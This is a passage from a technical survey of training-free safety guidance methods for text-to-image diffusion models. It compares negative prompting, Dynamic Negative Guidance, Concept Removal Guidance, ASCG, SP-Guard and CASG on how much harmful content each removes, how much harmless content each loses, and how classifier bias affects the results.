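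At the maximum setting, the classifiers still flagged 9% of images, but they wrongly flag about the same share of harmless images, so the true rate of harmful images was probably lower. However, most I2P prompts come from people who weren't trying to defeat a safeguard. On three collections of prompts designed to do so, Choi and colleagues measured attack success rates of 51% to 89% at the same setting. Researchers now use Safe Latent Diffusion mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

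### Scaling the push by the odds of harm

Koulischer and colleagues started from the target distribution they wanted, p(x) · (1 − p(harm | x)), and worked out the push that leads to it. Write h for p(harm | x). The chain rule gives

∇ log(1 − h) = − ∇h / (1 − h) = − [h / (1 − h)] · ∇ log h

Negative prompting already supplies the last factor, ∇ log h, as the difference between two predictions. So the guided score becomes

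∇ log p(x) − w · [h / (1 − h)] · [∇ log p(x | harm) − ∇ log p(x)]

The only new factor is h / (1 − h), the odds of harm. When harm is unlikely, this factor is close to zero, and so is the push. The factor is 1 when the probability of harm is 50% and 9 when it is 90%. In the example with two clusters, the push at w = 1 is now 4 · h, which is 4 at the centre of the harmful cluster and 0.001 at the centre of the benign one. This method, called Dynamic Negative Guidance, has the same target as a perfect safety classifier when the probabilities are exact, but it doesn't need a separate classifier.

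The sampler does have to estimate h as it goes along. It starts from a prior, which is a guess at how common the harmful content is before any image has formed. At each step the network predicts the next image in two ways: μ without the harmful description, and μ_harm with it. After the sampler has produced the actual next image xₜ, it updates the estimate:

log h(xₜ) = log h(xₜ₊₁) + (‖xₜ − μ‖² − ‖xₜ − μ_harm‖²) / 2σ²

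Here σ² is the variance of the randomness added at that step. If the new image is closer to the harmful prediction, h goes up. But h tends to fall much more than it rises. A network trained only on cats makes a terrible prediction for a half-finished truck, while a network trained on both cats and trucks predicts a cat reasonably well, so the cat-only network has little advantage even on cats. Koulischer and colleagues therefore scale down the updates, optionally add a small upward bias, and keep h between a minimum and a maximum.

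A one-dimensional test of Dynamic Negative Guidance used several bell-shaped clusters, one of them forbidden. With exact probabilities, the method gave the same result as guidance towards the allowed clusters, while negative prompting failed to reproduce the target distribution at all.

The experiments then removed one class at a time from two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs in ten categories). An ordinary generator supplied μ, and a second network trained only on the unwanted class supplied μ_harm. A classifier was used to measure how many unwanted images remained and how evenly the output covered the other nine classes. Among settings that left very few unwanted images, Dynamic Negative Guidance kept a better balance and better image quality than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion for all four classes tested in each set. Safe Latent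 Diffusion could preserve image quality better at low safety levels, for instance when the unwanted class had fallen only from 10% to 3% of the output.

Even the better method skewed the proportions of the remaining digits. When it removed the digit 0, it produced too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s.

Dynamic Negative Guidance was tested on only five prompts with Stable Diffusion 2. One asked for a British breakfast, which the model usually shows with an egg even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Both ordinary negative prompting and Dynamic Negative Guidance could remove the egg. When the negative prompt was instead the view of a skyline, ordinary negative prompting still altered the breakfast, while Dynamic Negative Guidance left it nearly unchanged. The settings were tuned separately for each prompt, and no classifier was used to check whether the unwanted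 objects had gone.

Chang and colleagues tested the same methods on a harder task, using 100 pairs of similar categories, such as two breeds of sled dog. They asked for one category in each pair while guiding away from the other. Negative prompting avoided the unwanted category in 99.96% of images but produced the wanted one in only 49.6%. Dynamic Negative Guidance avoided the unwanted category in 98.9% of images and produced the wanted one in 83.1%.

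Chang and colleagues' own method, ContrastiveCFG, reached 91.0% and 99.3%. It multiplies the push by 2 / (1 + e^(τd²)), where d is the distance between the predictions with and without the unwanted description and τ is a constant. The multiplier is close to 1 when the two predictions agree and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method doesn't require an estimate of the odds, but Chang and colleagues have no formula for its target distribution.

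### A limit on the estimated harm

One of Choi and colleagues' two objections to using the odds is numerical. The odds are 99 when h is 0.99 and 999 when h is 0.999, so a tiny error in estimating h can change the push tenfold. Practical versions therefore cap h or the resulting push.

They also argue that "not harmful" is not a single class. For handwritten digits, "not a zero" means one of the nine other digits. But nudity can appear with almost any subject and has no sharp boundary, and its opposite is every other picture a user might request. In their tests, the estimate of h usually stayed well below 1, which left the push close to zero. Increasing w from 1 to 10 raised the attack success rate on one set of nudity prompts from 52% to 64%. Larger updates to h lowered the rate to 13%, but such updates often blurred harmless images or oversaturated their colours.

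Concept Removal Guidance replaces the odds with an estimate of how strongly the unwanted concept is present. At each step it compares three noise predictions, made with the user's prompt, with a blank prompt and with a description of the harm:

‖ε_prompt − ε_blank‖² − ‖ε_prompt − ε_harm‖²

The comparison is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the harmful prediction than to the blank one. The concept-presence estimate, CP, sums these comparisons over the steps so far, with weights that depend on the noise level. It also gives the current step an extra weight, k, to forecast the finished image from the clean-image estimate.

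The sampler then looks for the smallest change to ε_prompt that brings CP down to a chosen limit τ. This is easy because, when the comparison is multiplied out, the squares of ε_prompt cancel:

2 · ε_prompt · Δ + b, where Δ = ε_harm − ε_blank

The term b does not depend on ε_prompt. The condition CP ≤ τ is therefore a linear inequality, and the predictions that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest way from a point to a flat boundary is straight towards it, at right angles. Here that means moving along −Δ, the same direction that negative prompting uses. Moving by ω · Δ lowers CP by k · ω · ‖Δ‖², so the new prediction is

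ε* = ε_prompt − ω · Δ, with ω = (CP − τ) / (k · ‖Δ‖²)

If CP is below the limit τ, nothing changes. Suppose k = 16, τ = 30 and ‖Δ‖² = 1. A CP estimate of 38 then gives ω = 0.5, and an estimate of 46 gives ω = 1. The push grows in proportion to the excess and never rises sharply as the odds do. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Choi and colleagues multiply ω by 1.8, which removes more harmful content but is no longer the smallest possible change.

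The comparison used three collections of nudity prompts written to evade safeguards. The last column shows how much guidance changed the images generated from 1,000 everyday captions, so lower is better.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | FID on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 62.6 |
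| Safe Text embedding Guidance | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 65.4 |
| Negative prompting | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

Concept Removal Guidance had the lowest attack success rate on two of the three collections and changed harmless images least. It took 4.8 seconds per image, about the same as Dynamic Negative Guidance, compared with 3.2 seconds for negative prompting or no guidance. On the newer SDXL, it cut the P4D rate to 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for negative prompting, but the two methods changed harmless images by almost the same amount. It was less successful with violence, where 25% to 30% of the images still counted as violent, although the next best method left 35% to 40%.

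Lowering the limit τ from 45 to 0 reduced the attack success rate on MMA-Diff from 21.4% to 7.9%, but increased the change in harmless images from 31.2 to 52.1, which is about the same as with negative prompting.

The tests favour the new method in one respect, because Choi and colleagues chose the words for their description of nudity by measuring which ones matched images from P4D and MMA-Diff prompts, two of the collections they then tested it on. A replacement list of eight words from the chatbot Grok gave 5.3% on P4D and 27.1% on MMA-Diff, which is worse than the tuned list but still well below negative prompting with the same words.

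The objection about "not harmful" is stronger against estimating the target than against the target itself. Once somebody has decided what counts as harmful, 1 − p(harm | x) has a definite meaning. But Bayes' rule needs p(harm), the overall share of harmful images, and nobody knows that share for every possible prompt. Concept Removal Guidance only partly avoids this problem. Its estimate approximates log p(x | harm) − log p(x), which equals log p(harm | x) − log p(harm). Because the method leaves out the unknown share, the limit τ has to account for it. Choi and colleagues set τ to 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 for SDXL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3, with a different k for the last.

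### What developers must specify in advance

An external classifier must be able to recognise the harmful content in images, which requires training on suitable examples or, as with CLIP, on enough captioned images for a short description of the content to be enough. The developer doesn't have to name the content for the generator, which helps with visual features that are hard to describe, and can update the classifier without changing the generator. Dynamic Negative Guidance has nearly the same training requirement in its small tests, where a separate network learned from examples of the unwanted class.

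Negative guidance on a text-to-image model needs only a description of the unwanted content, but the generator must already connect those words with the right images. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data, since a model that has never seen it may be unable to steer away from it. Their own evidence is mixed. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data with much of the sexual content filtered out. In a test of how often prompts naming a nationality produced nudity, this filtering combined with Safe Latent Diffusion worked better than guidance alone on the older model. The safety prompt may still have worked because the text encoder had not gone through the same filtering.

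The description also has to include each kind of harm. When Choi and colleagues guided only against nudity, 87% to 91% of the images from violent prompts were still violent, compared with 96% to 99% without guidance. Guiding only against violence reduced the nudity rate on P4D's prompts only from 85% to 83%. Running both corrections one after the other reduced violence to 22% to 26% and nudity on P4D to 4.6%, but increased the time per image to 6.4 seconds.

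Some methods need a numerical setting as well as a description of the unwanted content. Dynamic Negative Guidance starts from a prior probability of harm. The unwanted class made up about a tenth of both MNIST and CIFAR10, but Koulischer and colleagues set the prior to 25% for MNIST and 1% for CIFAR10 because those values worked best. They could find those values because they had a classifier to count the unwanted images that remained. A developer who sets the threshold for Concept Removal Guidance needs a similar check, so a method that uses no classifier while it generates images may still depend on one for its settings.

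## Over-suppression: how harmless content is lost

A safeguard can lose harmless content by refusing or altering a harmless request, by making the pictures for one prompt more alike, or by making some people and subjects appear less often. A test for one kind of loss can miss the others. Each kind is defined by comparing a model with the safeguard to the same model without it, counting only harmless pictures.

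Alteration happens when a request has a harmless answer, but the safeguard returns no picture or one that lacks something harmless the user asked for. In *SafeCtrl*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt about an artist rinsing off sweat in a snowy mountain hot spring. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced an explicit picture, although the scene could easily be shown without nudity. A safeguard that rewrites prompts replaced the bathing scene with somebody fully clothed taking pictures.

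Narrowing means that two harmless pictures drawn at random for the same prompt are on average more alike with the safeguard than without it. In *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026) show this effect with ordinary guidance towards a prompt. When they asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a fantasy landscape with castles and dragons, different random starts led to similar pictures at high guidance strength.

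Under-representation happens when a prompt leaves a choice open and the safeguard makes one harmless option less frequent. Suppose "a swimmer on a beach" produces a woman half the time without a safeguard and a third of the time with one. Women are then under-represented, even if every picture is flawless. A user may notice something missing from a single picture, but narrowing and under-representation are only visible across many pictures.

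Loss of image quality, such as blur or garish colours, is a separate problem. Ho and Salimans presented guidance as a way to trade variety for quality, so images can become sharper as they become more alike. Very strong guidance can also leave images varied but covered in coloured blotches. FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images, can rise in either case.

### Mistakes near the boundary

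Classifiers tend to raise false alarms on harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *ASCG* that the detector NudeNet can label people in swimwear and sports clothes as nude with high confidence. A filter that relied on NudeNet would block these pictures, and guidance based on it would push the sampler to cover the people up.

Moving the detector's threshold doesn't solve this, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual check of a nudity detector on collections of pictures chosen for their clear nudity. The detector had miss rates of 21% and 25% on two of the collections and also raised false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more of the missed nudity but flag more swimwear. The training data may partly explain these errors. *UnsafeBench* (2024) notes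 that Q16 and a widely used nudity detector were trained on real-world images, which may include few examples of some styles that generators produce.

### Scores that depend on who is in the picture

Some classifiers make more mistakes on images of certain groups of people. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three common classifiers of sexual and other "not safe for work" images. The classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even when the women were doing everyday things. They also tended to misjudge pictures of lighter-skinned people and younger people, which could affect harmless images of children.

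Guidance can amplify a bias that would make no difference to a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model draws equal numbers of male and female swimmers, all harmless, and that the safety score is 0.95 for the men and 0.80 for the women. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes everyone, but under guidance the women's share of the target distribution is

0.80ʷ / (0.80ʷ + 0.95ʷ)

The share of images showing women is 46% at w = 1, 30% at w = 5 and 15% at w = 10. If the prompt asks specifically for a woman, the sampler has less freedom to change who appears, so the same bias alters her clothes, her pose or the framing of the picture instead of causing under-representation.

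The direction of the bias depends on the classifier. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb compared older image classifiers with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and can give reasons for a verdict. They found large differences in strictness, and two of the models were stricter with pictures of men. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for women and has to audit the classifier that guides the sampler.

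Such an audit has to separate bias from real differences in what the pictures show. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a measure that could help, the share of the visible person that consists of bare skin:

body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

The numerator of the skin share excludes facial skin, because close-up portraits would otherwise have a high share. If a classifier gives women lower safety scores than men at the same skin share, differences in the amount of bare skin cannot explain the gap.

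Nudity classifiers also misjudge art, and their errors vary with the artistic style and the gender of the person shown. It is often impossible to tell from the pixels alone whether a painted nude is art or pornography. Medical pictures pose the same problem. A detector for exposed breasts will detect them in an illustration of a breast examination, and it can't indicate the picture's purpose because its labels cover only body parts.

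### How guidance narrows the output

Even an accurate classifier can reduce variety. In *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (2023), Dinh, Liu and Xu examined pictures that a classifier had guided towards a single dog breed, such as the Brittany spaniel. The dogs mostly faced the camera, while real photographs of the breed also showed dogs in action, against a range of backgrounds.

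In Dinh and colleagues' explanation, the classifier's probabilities add up to one, so making a picture more recognisable as a Brittany spaniel makes it less recognisable as an English springer spaniel. A running pose or a woodland background does little to separate the breeds, because both occur with either dog. The face separates them best, so the gradient pushes the picture towards a clear front view. Dinh and colleagues also found too many dogs in the same stretched-out pose and too many green lawns.

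Their remedy, Progressive Guidance, replaces the gradient for one class with a weighted sum over many:

Σ sᵢ · ∇ log p(classᵢ | x)

The weights sᵢ add up to one. Early in sampling, similar breeds get a substantial share of the weight, which lets features they share form. The weight then moves step by step to the requested breed. A safety score could similarly favour whatever most clearly separates safe pictures of people from unsafe ones, such as heavy clothing, but the dog experiments did not test this.

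Ventura and colleagues give a mathematical account of the narrowing. In a one-dimensional version of their model, the pictures for each prompt follow a bell curve with variance 0.5, and the centres of these curves have variance 1. All the pictures together then have variance 1.5. A bell curve's score pulls each point towards the centre with a force equal to its distance from the centre divided by the variance. Guidance at strength w adds w times the prompt's pull and subtracts w − 1 times the overall pull. If the guided curve has variance v, then

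1/v = w/0.5 − (w − 1)/1.5

The variance is 0.5 at w = 1, which is the correct value, but it falls to 0.21 at w = 3 and 0.09 at w = 7.5. The narrow curve pulls three times as hard as the broad one at the same distance, so subtracting the broad pull cancels only part of the extra force. The centre also moves outwards, which exaggerates whatever makes the prompt's pictures distinctive.

This calculation assumes that guidance reaches the curve for noise-free pictures, which a real sampler doesn't quite do. Ventura and colleagues instead followed the whole sampling process for bell-shaped data and proved that guidance never increases the final variance, whatever the number of dimensions. The proof covers only simple distributions, but they also found that variance fell as guidance strength rose when they generated 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

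*Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* is more optimistic, concluding that guidance reproduces the correct distribution when there are enough dimensions. Ventura and colleagues find that this holds when the number of classes grows slowly with the number of dimensions, but that the distortion persists when it grows exponentially. They consider exponential growth more realistic for text prompts, which can combine thousands of concepts in a huge number of ways.

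Ventura and colleagues trace the distortion to overlap between classes. Safe and unsafe pictures overlap near the boundary, so a safety classifier can cause distortion even though it usually has only two classes, which seems favourable. The loss also depends on how broad the safe class is. If safe pictures have 95% of the variance of all pictures, the same formula at w = 5 reduces their variance by a further 17%. For a prompt whose pictures have a third of the overall variance, the reduction is 73%. Guidance towards a broad safe class should therefore reduce variety much less than guidance towards a dog breed, with most of the loss near the boundary.

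Stronger guidance can narrow a model's output without eliminating variety. Pfrommer and colleagues tested an image model from the FLUX family on prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As the guidance strength rose, one version became more common, but the other remained even at high strength. They could predict which version would become more common from a picture generated with most of the starting noise removed.

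Choosing more varied starting noise can recover some of the variety lost to stronger guidance. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that, in tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, measures of variety fell as guidance strength rose from 3.5 to 7.5. More varied starting noise raised those measures across that range.

### Pushing at every step

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) links strong early guidance to a loss of overall variety and strong late guidance to a loss of variety in the details. For example, when the prompt was a futuristic city with flying cars and guidance was strongest near the end, the cars looked almost identical from picture to picture. Constant guidance left more variation in their shapes and positions.

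*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) gives a one-dimensional example in which guidance on very noisy inputs eliminated one of two modes. Switching guidance off at those noise levels restored the missing mode. The example used exact predictions, so errors in a trained network could not have caused the mode to disappear.

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling*, found that guidance from a separate classifier at every step can also fit an image to that classifier's peculiarities instead of to the intended category. Skipping guidance at many steps reduced the problem.

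Ventura and colleagues suggest a guidance schedule that starts strong and later falls below w = 1, where the prompt has less influence than Bayes' rule would give it. With Stable Diffusion, this produced more varied pictures than the usual schedules and kept them reasonably close to their prompts. They didn't test it for safety. A safety method that skips the late steps may miss harmful detail that forms there, and skipping the early steps may leave a harmful composition in place.

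### More strength, more damage: Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion, an early form of negative guidance with four preset strengths, shows how broad guidance can also alter harmless images. Kil and colleagues tested it on three collections of nudity prompts written to evade safeguards, and used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to sort the results into safe, partly nude, fully explicit and irrelevant. They also generated pictures from ordinary captions and used FID to measure their distance from the unguided model's pictures.

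| Setting | FID on ordinary captions | Fully explicit, UnlearnDiff | Fully explicit, Ring-A-Bell | Fully explicit, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 43.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Weak | 11.1 | 31.0% | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Medium | 12.3 | 16.9% | 60.8% | 66.9% |
| Strong | 14.6 | 8.5% | 45.6% | 57.2% |
| Maximum | 18.5 | 6.3% | 31.6% | 46.1% |

The distance on harmless captions rose from 11.1 at the weakest setting to 18.5 at the strongest, where 46% of the outputs on the hardest collection were still fully explicit. The weakest setting is a particularly poor trade-off because it noticeably changed ordinary pictures but removed hardly any explicit content on two of the three collections. Chance differences between two sets of pictures account for part of the 11.1, but probably less than half, since two fine-tuned models scored below 5 in the same test.

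At the maximum setting, the share of pictures irrelevant to the prompt also rose, from 3.8% without guidance to 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell. A nudity detector could count these pictures as successes because it finds no body parts in them.

*SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) attributes these results to the multiplier that Safe Latent Diffusion applies to its safety term. The multiplier is capped at 1, which is too low for very harmful prompts, and the safety guidance can be weakest where the user's prompt and the safety prompt are most alike. At the maximum setting, the guidance acts on most of the image, and Yu and Moon show cases where the new image looked very different from the original but was just as unsafe.

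### ASCG: deciding when and where to push

Kil and colleagues designed Adaptive Spatial Classifier Guidance (ASCG) to leave harmless generation steps and image regions alone. It uses a small classifier that works directly on Stable Diffusion's noisy compressed image, z. They trained the classifier on 6,000 generated pictures, split equally among everyday objects and animals, clothed people, nudity, and clothed people with artificial colour damage. The objects and animals teach the classifier not to flag things that aren't people, and the damaged pictures represent the effects of excessive guidance.

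At each step, ASCG does the following:

1. It computes a saliency map, which estimates how much each location contributes to the classifier's output for nudity. The technique, Grad-CAM, weights the classifier's internal feature maps by their influence on that output and keeps only the positive evidence.
2. It averages the map, compares the average with typical values from the training data and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If this number is 0.1 or less, the gate stays closed and the step runs without guidance.
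3. If the gate opens, ASCG converts each location's saliency to a number between 0 and 1 in the same way. Locations at or above a threshold form the mask. The threshold falls as sampling proceeds.
4. It computes a gradient g that points towards the safe class and away from the harmful one: g = ∇ log p(safe | z) − λ · ∇ log p(harm | z). The number λ sets the relative weight of the second part.
5. It multiplies the gradient by a large weight inside the mask and a small one outside it. Then it subtracts the result, times √(1 − aₜ), from the predicted noise.

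A picture doesn't have to look very suspicious to open the gate and trigger guidance, since a value of 0.1 corresponds to a saliency 1.28 standard deviations below the training average. The gradient also has a small effect outside the mask.

Kil and colleagues also tested the gate and the mask separately. The figures are shares of fully explicit pictures.

| Version | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
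|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, at every step | 11.3% | 30.4% | 46.5% |
| Gate only | 13.4% | 29.1% | 47.1% |
| Mask only | 12.0% | 21.5% | 44.4% |
| Gate and mask | 9.9% | 8.9% | 40.7% |

The gate alone made little difference, and the mask alone helped mainly on Ring-A-Bell. Together they did better on all three collections, which is surprising, since the gate only takes guidance away. Kil and colleagues offer no detailed explanation. The Ring-A-Bell percentages come from only 79 pictures, so the drop from 21.5% to 8.9% is from 17 pictures to 7. More importantly, the comparison includes no ordinary captions, so it doesn't show how much harmless content the gate or the mask saves.

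The complete ASCG method did well on ordinary captions, with an FID of 10.0, lower than Safe Latent Diffusion's at any setting. It also left fewer explicit pictures on MMA-Diffusion than Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting. SAFREE, which also needs no retraining, had a slightly lower FID of 9.0 and left 20.2% of the MMA-Diffusion pictures explicit, half of ASCG's share. ASCG did better on Ring-A-Bell, leaving 8.9% of pictures explicit against SAFREE's 12.7%.

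How safe ASCG looks depends on whether partly nude pictures count as failures. On UnlearnDiff, NudeNet flagged 69.7% of ASCG's pictures, more than the 64.1% it flagged without guidance. Qwen3-VL rated 9.9% as fully explicit and another 47.9% as partly nude. Kil and colleagues count partly nude pictures as successes and argue that NudeNet's oversensitivity rewards over-suppression. Their standard suits a service that allows swimwear and some bare skin, but a children's drawing app would need a stricter one.

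### SP-Guard: matching the push to the prompt

SP-Guard, Yu and Moon's alternative to Safe Latent Diffusion, needs no classifier while it generates a picture. It estimates the danger of a prompt from the diffusion model's own predictions. For the first 10 of 50 steps, it compares two directions, each measured from the prediction for a blank prompt:

- the direction towards the user's prompt, ε_prompt − ε_blank
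- the direction towards an unsafe concept, ε_unsafe − ε_blank

Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. SP-Guard averages the similarity over the ten steps for each unsafe concept and takes the highest average as the prompt's risk score, P. It treats a negative score as zero, which switches the guidance off.

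From then on, SP-Guard subtracts the unsafe direction, multiplied by

λ · P · M

The strength λ starts at 4 and later drops to 1, because strong guidance near the end can cause visible flaws. The selective mask M is zero except in the 10% of the compressed image's numbers where the unsafe direction is largest. There it lies between 1 and 2 and is higher where the user's direction and the unsafe direction agree. With λ = 4 and M = 1.2, a prompt with a risk score of 0.5 gets a multiplier of 2.4, and one with a score of 0.05 gets 0.24.

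Yu and Moon averaged the outputs of four safety classifiers. They also used LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, to compare each guided picture with its unguided counterpart. FID here measures the distance from a reference set of images, so the unguided model also has an FID score.

| Method | Unsafe, I2P | Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | LPIPS on I2P | FID on ordinary captions |
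|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25.2% | 78.5% | 67.3% | – | 19.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 19.5% | 74.7% | 64.0% | 0.17 | 20.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 10.0% | 33.8% | 41.9% | 0.56 | 33.9 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 48.6% | 0.39 | 20.8 |

On ordinary captions, SP-Guard did about as little damage as Safe Latent Diffusion's weak setting, but its safety was closer to that of the maximum setting. It was safer than the maximum setting on Ring-A-Bell but less safe on I2P and MMA-Diffusion. Nearly half of the MMA-Diffusion pictures still counted as unsafe.

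### When the harm is the whole scene

Selective methods work best when the harm has a clear location, such as an exposed body part or a pool of blood. But a portrait beside a coffin can be a threat even though neither the face nor the coffin is harmful on its own. A saliency map may then cover almost the entire picture, so guidance alters harmless areas too, which ASCG was meant to avoid. The map may also highlight only one harmless object, such as the coffin, so that the sampler alters it but the scene remains threatening. Kil and colleagues tested their method only on nudity, so their results don't show how often either failure happens.

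SP-Guard's mask always covers 10% of the compressed image's values. If harmful content fills half the picture, at least four-fifths of that content gets no guidance at any given step, though the mask can move between steps. SP-Guard also waits ten steps before intervening, when the layout of the scene may already have formed.

SafeCtrl, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, adds trained modules to a frozen generator. One module produces a risk map M, and another supplies a safe alternative Z′ to the text's normal influence Z on the picture. The two are then blended:

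Z · (1 − M) + Z′ · M

On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections fell from 586 to 55, compared with 212 for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. FID on ordinary captions barely changed, from 14.9 to 15.2. Precise placement doesn't determine what should count as harmful, though. Zhang and colleagues include among their successes a ghost that became a snowman and a monster that the method steered towards a cat, but someone designing a Halloween card would consider both changes over-suppression.

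Gates and masks also inherit the bias of whatever controls them. If a classifier wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men, its gate will open more often for women, and the mask will only limit the unnecessary changes to part of the picture. When the classifier fails to recognise harmful content, the gate stays closed and the sampler produces the same harmful picture as the unguided model.

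## Incomplete exclusion: why some harmful content survives

Harmful content can survive guidance for four reasons. The classifier or safety prompt may not cover it. Guidance against one kind of harm may counteract guidance against another. Guidance may be applied after the image's content has settled, or be too weak to change it. And the harmful features may be so closely tied to harmless ones that the sampler can't remove one without the other. Several of the benchmarks below consist of prompts written to evade safeguards, so failure rates on them are much higher than ordinary users would see.

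### Harm that the safeguard doesn't cover

Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompting push away from a written description, so they depend on somebody having thought of the right words. SAFREE, a method from 2024, also starts from a list of harmful words, but it edits the prompt instead of the image. The text encoder turns the listed words into vectors, and these vectors span a subspace. As Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, describe it, SAFREE removes the part of the prompt's embedding p that lies in this subspace:

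p⊥ = (I − P) · p

Here I is the identity matrix and P is the projection onto the harmful subspace. In two dimensions, if the harmful direction is (1, 0), the embedding (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Everything outside the subspace stays, including any harmful content that the listed words don't capture.

*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) argues that such edits work less well on newer generators. Older generators encode prompts with CLIP, which keeps the meanings of individual words fairly separate. Newer ones use language models, which spread a harmful meaning across the embedding of the whole sentence. Results in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. On the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, SAFREE cut the attack success rate from 79.7% to 27.8% with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 30.4%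 to 27.8% with Stable Diffusion 3.

Sometimes the prompt contains nothing for a word list to match. In a harmless example from Kim and colleagues, the prompt asked for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced the style of Munch's *The Scream*, though the prompt mentioned neither Munch nor the painting. A developer who wanted to exclude that style would have had to anticipate that this prompt could produce it.

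Classifiers have the same problem, but with missing examples instead of missing words. If the training data contained nothing like a harmful mode, the classifier may give that mode a high safety score, as with the unrecognised harm in the earlier four-mode example. Generators can also combine concepts they learned separately, which makes it hard to collect examples of everything they might produce.

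### Safety directions that conflict

Adding missing words to a safety prompt can weaken the safeguard. Xiang and colleagues applied Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different safety prompts. They used NudeNet to judge the results for 500 sexual prompts and Q16 for 500 violent ones.

| Safety prompt | Harmful images from sexual prompts | Harmful images from violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
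| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

The matched safety prompt removed nearly all the sexual images, while the full list, which includes the same words, left almost half of the outputs harmful.

Some harmful content may survive because pushing an image away from one kind of harm can move it towards another. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the direction towards sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction towards hateful content is (−0.5, 0.87), 120 degrees apart. A push away from hateful content then moves the image by (0.5, −0.87), which is half a unit towards sexual content. Xiang and colleagues call such disagreement directional inconsistency. When they plotted the directions for real prompts,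 some overlapped and others pointed in opposite ways, and the pattern changed during sampling.

The second effect, directional attenuation, arises when the sampler combines the directions. The average of the two is (0.25, 0.43), so a push away from the average moves the image only a quarter of a unit away from sexual content. Quadrupling the strength restores the lost push but also moves the image 1.7 units in a direction unrelated to sexual content. If the directions were exactly opposite, no strength would help. Safe Latent Diffusion makes one prediction for the whole list instead of averaging the directions, but Xiang and colleagues measured the angle between the combined direction and each category's own and found that, on sexual prompts, the combined direction kept notably little of the sexual one.

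The evidence for attenuation is stronger than the evidence that a mismatched direction makes things worse. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is 26 of the 500 prompts, and it almost vanished with a more detailed list of hate-related words, which gave 67.4%. Conflict also depends on the kind of harm, since every mismatched direction helped on violent prompts. The problem was milder in Stable Diffusion 3, where the matched prompt cut harmful images from 51.0% to 7.8% and the full list cut them to 18.2%. SAFREE had the problem too, with 32.6% for the matched category and 63.0% for all categories together.

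Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), steers away from one category of harm at a time. When CASG is used with Safe Latent Diffusion, the network predicts the noise at each step for the user's prompt, for every category of harm, and for an empty prompt. CASG subtracts the empty-prompt prediction from each of the others to get a direction, then steers away only from the category whose direction is closest to that of the user's prompt. When used with SAFREE, CASG instead picks the category whose subspace contains the largest part of the prompt's embedding.

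CASG reduced the harmful rate of Safe Latent Diffusion from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P and from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, without noticeably changing ordinary pictures. Some of the improvement on T2VSafetyBench depended on an unlucky choice of default words. When synonyms replaced them, the rate was 14.8% without CASG and 10.6% with it. Asking GPT-4o to label each prompt once, before sampling, was less reliable. This did well on T2VSafetyBench, where 12.3% of images were harmful, but on another benchmark it left 20.1% harmful, compared with 15.7% for plain Safe Latent Diffusion and 9.8% for CASG.

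With seven categories, CASG increases the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. It also corrects for only one harm at each step, which is a weakness when a scene is both gory and sexual. The table shows that steering away from violence does little to reduce sexual content. CASG can switch categories between steps, but then it corrects for each harm in fewer steps. Concept Removal Guidance can avoid this by correcting for both harms at every step.

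### When an image's content settles

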